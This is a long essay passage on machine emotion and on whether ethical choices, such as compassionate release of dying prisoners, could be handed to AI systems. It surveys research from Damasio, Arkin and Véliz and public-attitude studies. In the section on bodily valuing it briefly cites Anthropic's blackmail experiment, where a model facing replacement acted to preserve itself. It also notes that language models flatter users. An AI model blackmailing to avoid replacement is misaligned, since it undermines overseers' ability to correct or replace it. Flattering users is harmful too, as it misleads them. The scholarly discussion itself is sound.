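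In the first test, the model's stored experiences included being robbed, bitten by a dog and falling through a floor in a warehouse district. It then wrote about walking down a quiet residential street after sunset. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wasn't told which memories the model had, rated how threatening the stories were from 1 to 10. The average was 3.45 with no memory, 4.88 with the revived emotion alone, 6.60 with a written description of the experiences, and 7.33 with both. The revived emotion didn't make a sunny marketplace more threatening, so its effect depended on the setting. Google makes both models, so the rater was less independent than Glover suggests when he describes Gemini as coming from a different company.

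Glover calls his second test a simplified Iowa Gambling Task, but it had no cards, wins or losses. The model chose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been injured or delayed, and a safe red one. Left to itself, it usually chose blue, because it was biased towards that colour and towards whichever path came first. Glover collected 40 valid answers in each condition, half of them with the blue path first:

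| What the model had | Good choices overall | Good choices with the blue path first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 0% |
| Revived emotion alone | 22% | Not given |
| Written knowledge alone | 52% | 10% |
| Both | 80% | 70% |

Glover concludes that emotion can't replace knowledge but helps turn it into action, as Damasio's theory would predict. His figures support a narrower conclusion, that the revived emotion helped the model overcome an irrelevant bias from the order of the paths. They imply that when the red path came first, the model chose well about 95% of the time with knowledge alone and 90% with knowledge and emotion together, so all of the improvement came from trials in which the order favoured the wrong answer. There is no sign that emotion improved the model's choices otherwise.

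It is also unclear whether the vector's emotional content mattered. A random vector of the same strength might have weakened the bias too, letting the written knowledge take effect, but none of the four conditions included one. The vector had to be four times as strong as in the first test, and at that strength about half of the model's responses drifted into unrelated stories. A larger model might need a weaker vector.

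Even if the method works, it has risks. Glover warns that one disaster could make a system avoid every similar case, that a few unrepresentative cases could bias it, and that someone could plant a misleading memory. If the first prisoner a system released went on to commit a murder, it might be less likely to release the next hundred. A governor might react the same way, but would probably remember why.

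### Guilt as a number

In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) gave a simulated military robot a variable they called guilt. The variable rises when the robot does more damage than predicted, and as it rises, the robot loses weapons. A separate component, the ethical governor, checks each attack against rules before the robot fires. In one simulation, it blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the rules protected the cemetery as a cultural landmark.

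Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, explain the guilt rule in more detail. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its forecast. If the damage is worse by more than a set margin, the robot calculates:

guilt added = a × (weighted harm − θ)

Here θ is a threshold that people set at the start of the mission, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more important missions. In an example from Arkin's team, each civilian death adds 1 to the weighted harm. Civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance justified add 50 for each level of underestimate, and excess damage to buildings adds 25 for each level. The weight for killing someone on the robot's own side is infinite, so one such death disables every weapon. The researchers stress that they chose all these numbers arbitrarily.

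In the example, a is 0.75 and θ plays no part. The robot bombs a target, expecting no harm to civilians, but two civilians die and a nearby building is badly damaged. Both forecasts were wrong by one level, so the guilt added is:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The robot's guilt level now exceeds the limit for guided bombs, its most destructive weapons. The level never falls during a mission, so the robot can't use the bombs again on this one. It attacks a second target with missiles, and more civilians die. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100, which disables all the weapons until people have reviewed the mission or an operator overrides the system. The robot can still do other work, such as reconnaissance.

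The choice of numbers greatly affects how soon the robot is disarmed. If every attack did the same harm as the first, the second would take the total to 115.5 and disarm the robot. On a high-priority mission, where a is 0.5, each attack would add only 38.5. The robot could then stay armed until after the third attack, by which time six civilians would be dead.

The two deaths also contribute only 2 of the 77 points of weighted harm, and the rest comes from the bad forecasts. If the robot had correctly predicted that 20 civilians would die, and the target had been important enough to justify their deaths, they would have added at most 15 points to its guilt. The variable therefore mostly measures how far the damage exceeded what the robot expected or was allowed to cause. Such an excess is a sensible reason to stop using a weapon, but a soldier who felt guilty only about such errors would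 seem callous.

Arkin and colleagues say that the robot doesn't experience guilt. It can still interrupt its plan. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon suggested in 1967 that emotion interrupts what people are doing when something more urgent comes up. Ordinary computers have interrupts too, as when a laptop with a low battery stops what it is doing and saves its work. Interrupting a task doesn't require feeling, but somebody has to decide what is urgent enough to justify stopping.

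IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that artificial guilt starts working only after the robot has committed an atrocity. Human guilt also comes afterwards, but people learn to anticipate it. Arkin's adaptor doesn't learn to do this or correct the forecasts that went wrong; it can only take weapons away. His team planned a review after each mission that might add new rules, but hadn't built it. An engineer could go further and have the robot estimate the guilt an attack would cause, then subtract it from the attack's value before firing. This would still require no feeling, but it would depend on the same unreliable forecasts.

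Compassion may be harder to program. Arkin and colleagues found few models of it to build on, but argued that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war already shows compassion to civilians. This overstates what obedience achieves, because compassion can require more than the law does. A robot that only avoided forbidden attacks would have had no reason to spare the soldier whom Orwell let go. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to add compassion and empathy to robots that look after children or elderly people.

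### Keeping promises

The online essay *Guilt* uses a lawyer, Mr Dewey, to illustrate the link Frank saw between guilt and trust. An angel punishes Mr Dewey whenever he swindles a client, so clients can trust him without believing that he is kind.

A program can use a number in place of a feeling of guilt. Martinez-Vaquero and Han modelled guilt in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a counter that records how often a player has done wrong, and a threshold at which the player must make amends, for example by apologising or punishing itself. They used this model to study when guilt increases cooperation. In the example of Ravi and Ann's harvest, the calculation is the same whether Ravi feels the penalty or a program subtracts it.

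For a commitment to work, other people must know about the penalty and believe that nobody will remove it. A simple program has an advantage because its owner could publish the code, which is better evidence than a blush. But the owner could change the code once Ann had helped with the harvest, just as an operator can override Arkin's adaptor. So Ann would be trusting the owner rather than the program. A language model poses a further problem, because nobody can yet read its billions of parameters and confirm that it will keep a promise.

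### Does valuing need a body?

In all these designs, people decide what counts as a loss. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, think current machines lack goals of their own. Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. A living thing has its own goal of staying alive, which it pursues through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as its temperature within the range it can survive. Animals with minds can sense how well this is going through feelings such as hunger and pain.

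Man and Damasio suggest building robots from soft materials, with sensors that detect the state of their bodies. Artificial neural networks could then connect what happens outside the robot with what happens inside it. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that an indestructible robot doesn't need signals that it requires repair, whereas one that senses its own vulnerability should act to protect itself. Man and Damasio think such a machine might acquire an equivalent of feeling, and might care about what it does.

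A program that maximises its score has no stake in the result. The upper confidence bound program loses nothing when it draws a bad card. But a machine may not need a stake of its own to judge well for others. People usually want a judge who has no personal interest in the case. A machine that had to look after itself might also be more dangerous. Arkin hoped that military robots would be better than soldiers at holding their fire, an advantage they would lose if they feared damage. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the model played an AI that was about to be replaced, and a stronger drive to survive would be unlikely to help in that situation.

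Man and Damasio anticipate part of this problem. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), they propose two rules for such robots, to feel good and to feel empathy. Empathy would give the robot a reason to care about others' suffering as well as its own. But the rules can conflict. A rescue robot with a failing battery may have to choose between recharging and going back for one more person, and neither rule determines which should come first. People with healthy bodies also choose badly in such cases.

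Damasio returned to the subject in *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness* (2026), which, according to its publisher, discusses the risks of AI and its "mimicry of the conscious mind". In Infobae's review, *El neurocientífico que desafió a Descartes* (2026), the neuroscientist David Eagleman explains Damasio's view that a language model can describe thirst in a hundred ways without having felt it. On this view, a mind arises only when a living body gives its internal processes urgency, value and consequences. One part of the human mind continually monitors the body and marks whatever else the mind is doing as good, bad or neutral.

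According to the introduction to Eagleman's review, no machine will truly feel without hunger, pain or metabolism. Damasio was less categorical in the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026). Asked whether a vulnerable body could make an AI conscious, he said it could, "but not like our consciousness". He thinks being easy to unplug or smash isn't the same as living, because a robot isn't born, doesn't grow and doesn't decline towards death. *Why Consciousness Needs a Body* (Shermer, 2026) also describes him as leaving room for a different form of machine consciousness.

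Damasio's main evidence is that damage to the brainstem, which receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut, can abolish consciousness, while damage to the cortex usually only impairs it. This is good evidence that people need a working brainstem to be conscious, but weaker evidence that consciousness comes from sensing the body, because the brainstem also keeps people awake. Damasio also tells Nautilus that consciousness gives people the power to behave well or badly. So even if he is right about where consciousness comes from, a machine that felt hunger and pain might have terrible values of its own.

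### Can there be emotion without feeling?

In *Can machines have emotions?*, the philosopher Vaidya (2024) criticises what he calls the naïve argument, that machines can't have emotions because emotions require a capacity to feel and machines can't feel. He denies that every emotion requires this capacity, but doesn't try to prove that machines have it.

His main example is anger. Suppose a colleague takes the credit for Maria's work. She is furious, but she has a meeting to run, so she breathes slowly until her heart stops racing and the hot feeling has gone. She still judges that the colleague has wronged her, and she may act on this judgement tomorrow. Vaidya thinks she is still angry. If so, anger doesn't require the feeling or the bodily change, and only the judgement remains. A machine with general intelligence could make the same judgement and so could be angry. He thinks rage, however,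 does require a feeling.

One could object that Maria's anger has been replaced by a series of milder emotions, each with its own feeling. Vaidya replies that this would create far too many emotions, because every small drop in her heart rate would produce a new kind of anger. Another objection is that anger without any feeling is absurd. He answers that experienced meditators can lose the feeling and keep the judgement, which is often their aim in meditating.

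Vaidya's account is harder to defend for people whose feelings persist despite their judgement, like the visitor on the glass floor. He says such a person has the feelings that usually go with fear but need not have the emotion itself, whereas most people would say she is afraid.

It is also doubtful that the judgement is enough for anger. Once Maria has calmed down, one could say she still has a grievance but is no longer angry. A magistrate may conclude, without being angry, that a burglar has wronged a family and deserves punishment. Vaidya could reply that anger requires the wrong to affect the angry person or someone they care about. But then a machine would need to care about someone before it could be angry, and Man and Damasio would ask how it could care about anyone when it has nothing to lose.

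If Vaidya is right, a machine that can judge that someone has been wronged can already have anger, one of the main moral emotions. This would undermine the argument against automation. The argument's claim that moral judgement needs anger would also become trivial, because anger would itself be a judgement that someone has done wrong.

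## Which ethical choices could be handed to AI systems?

Even if Vaidya is right that a machine could be angry without feeling anything, it wouldn't follow that a prison service should let one decide who goes to a hospice. People who argue about handing over ethical choices may be arguing about any of three things:

- Verdicts: would the system decide well?
- Accountability: could it answer for its decisions, as an official might have to answer to a dead prisoner's family?
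- Authority: should people give up the decision, even to a system that would make it well?

People happily let a pocket calculator do their arithmetic because it gets sums right, even though it can't be accountable for anything. Ethical choices are harder to hand over because good verdicts, accountability and authority all matter at once. If emotion reveals what matters or keeps people's attention on it, a system without emotion may reach bad verdicts. If being accountable for a wrong involves remorse, a system that feels nothing can't be accountable. Arguments from emotion are less relevant to authority, which depends more on who has the right to decide and on what happens to people who stop making ethical choices themselves.

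### Rules, proxies and learning

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compared robots that only follow moral rules to psychopaths, and thought such robots would be dangerous because they lacked full moral agency. He suggested building robots that learn to appear to have emotions, since people also rely on appearances when they judge one another.

Robots are only partly comparable to psychopaths. Many psychopaths recognise moral wrongs and commit them anyway, for money or excitement. A robot has no such temptations unless its goals create them. It is more likely to fail because its rules don't cover the case, and giving it a sorrowful expression wouldn't fix that.

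In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) makes an argument about machines much like McDowell's about written rules. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. But children cry when they are vaccinated, so the programmer has to add an exception, and then another for the next case. In Véliz's view, the robot is always pursuing a stand-in for morality.

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) thinks machines could learn what matters instead of being given a list of it. Infants pick up the structure of a language mostly by listening and predicting, with little instruction, and he suggests that they learn about people's goals and feelings in a similar way. A machine might also learn to model what someone wants or fears and give that weight in its decisions, without feeling those desires or fears itself. He compares this to a program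 that learns to translate a French poet's line about the snows of "antan" as the snows "of yesteryear", rather than "of previous years", without feeling nostalgic.

A classification by the philosopher James Moor, explained in *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022), makes the disagreement clearer. An explicit ethical agent recognises morally relevant facts and uses them to decide. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and thoughts that are about things. Moor recommends that engineers aim for explicit agents. Véliz thinks any explicit agent would also have to be a full one, because in her view nothing can respond adequately to ethical problems without being able to feel.

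Language models make Railton's proposal more plausible than it was in 2020, though they may still go wrong in unfamiliar cases. Neither philosopher's argument can establish in advance whether a system's verdicts are good enough, so they need to be tested for each kind of decision.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Véliz's main concern is accountability. She imagines "moral zombies", creatures that behave exactly like moral people but feel nothing. They give to charity and apologise when they hurt someone, but never feel pity or remorse. Algorithms, she argues, resemble them in the decisions they make about people. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

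1. An accountable agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, it must understand what it means to hurt or help someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand this.
4. Algorithms feel neither.
5. So algorithms can't be accountable.

Suppose a woman tells a moral zombie that it is standing on her foot and hurting her. It moves, but Véliz doubts that her pain is its reason for moving, because it has no idea what pain is. Véliz doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

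Step 3 is hard to test. A doctor who has never had kidney stones can learn from patients how bad they are, but that doctor has felt other pains. Everyone we know to be a moral agent has felt something, so we can't tell from human examples whether moral agency requires feeling or whether all human agents just happen to have it.

Some of Véliz's descriptions also fit today's systems less well. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. Language models often change their answers when a user gives them an argument, and they refuse some requests. Véliz could reply that they have been trained to respond to such words and that the reasons still don't matter to them.

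Gudmunsen (2023) argues in the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* that moral agents need not be conscious, because people are good at telling which non-human creatures are moral agents but often don't know which are conscious, so they can't be using consciousness as a condition. For example, people don't need to know whether a wasp has feelings to decide not to blame it for stinging. But the wasp's inability to reason is enough to excuse it, so the example doesn't show that people would, or should, blame something that reasoned well and felt nothing.

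Gudmunsen thinks that no existing machine is a moral agent. A moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, and ordinary AI systems can't meet both conditions because they get their moral verdicts by deferring to people. Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial agents evolve, as simulated organisms do in artificial life research, until they have values of their own. They might then offer a non-human point of view that could help people notice their own biases.

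Such an agent might be able to answer for its decisions, but it would be strange to put it in charge of prisoners. Nobody would have chosen its values, and evolution does not reliably produce good ones. As its decisions become more its own, the public has less reason to expect them to be good.

Véliz also has a practical argument that doesn't depend on what machines feel. Locking up a robot would be only for show, because it doesn't value freedom. If people blame the machine anyway, those who designed, bought and supervised it escape blame and have less reason to be careful. This is her best argument, but it supports a narrower conclusion than a ban. Just as engineers can be held accountable when a bridge collapses, a system that can't be accountable may still make decisions if some person is accountable for them.

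That person can be hard to find because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains, many people and technologies may have contributed to a harm, which makes it hard to connect any one person directly to it. If a program wrongly turned down a dying man, the supplier, the ministry and the governor could each blame the others. Railton points out that people already deal with powerful agents that have no feelings, such as companies and governments, which keep contracts and follow norms. But companies consist of people who can feel ashamed, refuse an order or go to prison.

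### A son and his phone

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) describes a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in worse health. Otherwise, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher, but he has often put his own family first. Adam can't decide, so he downloads an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

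Most readers will feel that something has gone wrong, though nobody would object if Adam used an app to work out mortgage interest. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, says the difference is that a sum is the same problem whoever does it, while a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam regrets the choice, he can't pass his remorse on to the app.

Sparrow also thinks that the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived by it and banal on a tea towel. People with moral authority stand behind their words, and their lives, faces and voices show that they know what is at stake. A machine has no such life, so its advice can be worth no more than a book's.

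The example is less decisive than it looks. Adam would have been just as shallow if he had obeyed a priest without thinking, so his mistake may be not thinking rather than asking a machine. Books also change how people see their dilemmas. Adam is choosing as a son, whereas a prison governor acts for the public, and two governors with the same file should reach the same decision whatever their life histories. Sparrow's argument is therefore stronger for personal choices than for official ones, although a prisoner may reasonably want to hear a refusal from someone who will take responsibility for it.

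### An adviser without feelings

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an AI adviser that would help people live up to their own values. For example, someone who cares about the environment may not know which bin to put a cup in. The adviser would ask about the user's principles, gather the facts and rank the options. It would be impartial and free of emotion, though it might still tell someone that compassion or anger was appropriate.

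Giubilini and Savulescu list four things that emotion does in moral life. It gives people a shortcut when they can't work out the consequences, draws their attention to what matters, lets them endorse a judgement, and moves them to act on it. Giubilini and Savulescu expect an artificial moral adviser to do the first two better than emotion does, but they accept that it can't endorse a judgement for the user or supply the motivation. Sensors might still warn someone who was about to make a decision in a bad state, such as with low blood sugar, which one study linked to aggression between spouses.

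An AI adviser that starts from the user's principles will repeat the user's mistakes. If Huckleberry Finn had told it what he believed about slavery and property, it would have advised him to report Jim. Giubilini and Savulescu want experts to build in basic limits, such as a rule against advising anyone to steal. But in Huck's society, helping a slave escape counted as stealing, so this limit would have made the advice worse.

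They reply more convincingly that surprising advice can make people rethink their principles. A utilitarian whose adviser recommends giving away half of his income might decide to give a third, or might abandon utilitarianism. Huck could have been so appalled by the advice to report Jim that he questioned the beliefs behind it, but then he would be using his sympathy to correct the adviser. The system works best for users who have feelings of their own and are willing to argue with it. It would also have to disagree with them sometimes, which is a problem for language models that flatter their users.

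### What will people accept?

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of North Americans recruited online. In several, participants read about a decision that either a person or a computer would make, and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make it.

| Decision | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
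| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People objected to the computer even when the operation succeeded, so they weren't just afraid of bad results. They were much happier for a machine to advise than to decide. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor with the computer's advice, 32 chose the doctor alone and only four chose the computer alone.

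Bigman and Gray think people object to machines making moral decisions partly because they believe machines can't fully think or feel. In the parole study, people rated the computer at 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. The difference in thinking accounted statistically for about half of the gap in acceptability, and the difference in feeling for only about a tenth. In the missile study, feeling accounted for more of the gap than thinking did, at about two-thirds. In the study where the child recovered, only thinking made a reliable difference. The evidence that people object to a lack of emotion in particular is therefore mixed. Participants in the parole study were also told that the victims' emotional testimony was important, which may have skewed the result.

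These figures are correlations. When Bigman and Gray gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, participants found its decision about as acceptable as when it spoke flatly (2.43 versus 2.29, a difference that could be due to chance). But participants still hardly believed it could feel, so this was a weak test.

Evidence of a computer's skill can change whether people prefer it to a doctor. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people preferred the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. But people who saw only one of the two, and so couldn't compare them, found an expert computer no more acceptable than an average one.

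Later studies complicate the picture. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes work by Laakasuo suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey orders out of respect for a patient's wishes. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* reports two experiments in which people judged the same moral choices to be less moral when the robot making them looked human. Making machines seem more like people may therefore not win trust. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had 299 American adults compare moral evaluations by people and by the language model GPT-4 without knowing which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on most measures, including trustworthiness. People may therefore admire a machine's moral reasoning and still not want it to make the decision.

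Neither public dislike nor public trust shows how well a machine would decide. But dislike matters for official decisions, because a prison service needs prisoners, victims and voters to accept its decisions as legitimate.

### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people could lose moral skills by handing decisions to machines. Like Aristotle, she thinks people learn to judge well by practising, so they may get worse at it if technology removes their chances to practise. She also accepts that technology could improve moral skills if people designed it for that purpose.

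There is some evidence that relying on AI weakens other skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, and spotting a growth is different from weighing a man's last wishes. But the loss of a moral skill might be even harder to notice, because no later test would show what a governor had missed.

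Vallor's worry is strongest where people decide often and learn from the results. Few governors can have had much practice at deciding on compassionate release, because there were only 28 such releases in England and Wales between 2021 and 2025. A system that showed them earlier cases and what happened to the prisoners could give them more experience than they get now, provided they had to form their own view before seeing its answer.

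### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, a person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A separate directive for police and prisons bans harmful decisions of this kind unless a law allows them and provides at least a right to human intervention.

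Having a person sign off on a decision may not be enough to avoid these rules. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including some that estimate whether a person will reoffend. The people who oversee these systems must have the competence, training and authority to do so, and must be able to understand the systems' limits, guard against trusting them too readily, and override or stop them. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

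None of this applies directly in an English prison. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's limits on automated decisions, but kept stricter ones for decisions that use sensitive information such as medical records. These laws protect a person's chance to reach another human being, but they don't require that human being, or an overseer under the AI Act, to feel pity or any other emotion.

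### Governing and doing tasks

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should keep and whether they should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI (Mills, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Axios, 2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control" (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

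Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek report, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. All three men run or help to run companies that compete to sell AI, so their statements are weak evidence of what those companies will do.

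As these reports describe it, the dispute was about authority and hardly involved emotion. It would remain even if everyone agreed that the machines judged better than people. Amodei distinguishes AI that governs people from AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car. Compassionate release involves both, since summarising a medical report is a task and keeping a dying man in prison is a use of state power over him.

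### The dying prisoner

Automation would probably save officials little time because so few prisoners are released, though nobody knows how many apply. It would also be hard to test. Even if a system agreed with a careful panel on all 28 released prisoners, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as 10%. The test would also not measure wrongful refusals, which are the mistakes that matter most here.

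In the first case, the system only advises. It reads the 200-page file and lists whatever might matter, including the nurse's note about the man's friend. An instruction to report every close relationship could largely replace a governor's pity in picking out such details, and the prison service could check whether this works by planting similar notes in test files. The system could also chase late medical reports, so that less depends on whether the governor feels guilty about the delay. But a governor who reads only a tidy summary may never feel the pity that would have made them question it. Seeing the prisoner, or at least reading the nurse's own words, would help prevent this.

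If the system decides and an official reviews its decisions, emotion has a different role. The official needs to feel uneasy about a refusal that looks correct on paper, but after approving 50 sensible decisions in a row, most people will have stopped looking for a bad one. The prison service could make officials record their own view before they see the system's. It could also insert some deliberately wrong decisions to see who notices. These checks replace some of the unease, but only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

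If an AI system decided alone, nobody involved in the decision would feel uneasy about it or dread having made a mistake. Logs, appeals and a named official who answers for the system could provide part of the check that those feelings provide. But they couldn't replace a person who might have noticed something that no rule covered, and an appeal would probably take too long to help a man with three weeks to live.

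The first screening of applications still looks like the safest place to let a system act alone, but it would be safer to let it only forward applications, not refuse them. It could send every plausible application straight to headquarters without asking anyone, because a mistake would take up an hour or two of an official's time. A governor should decide on any refusal and tell the prisoner in person, and the thought of having to face him might be a good reason to reread the file.
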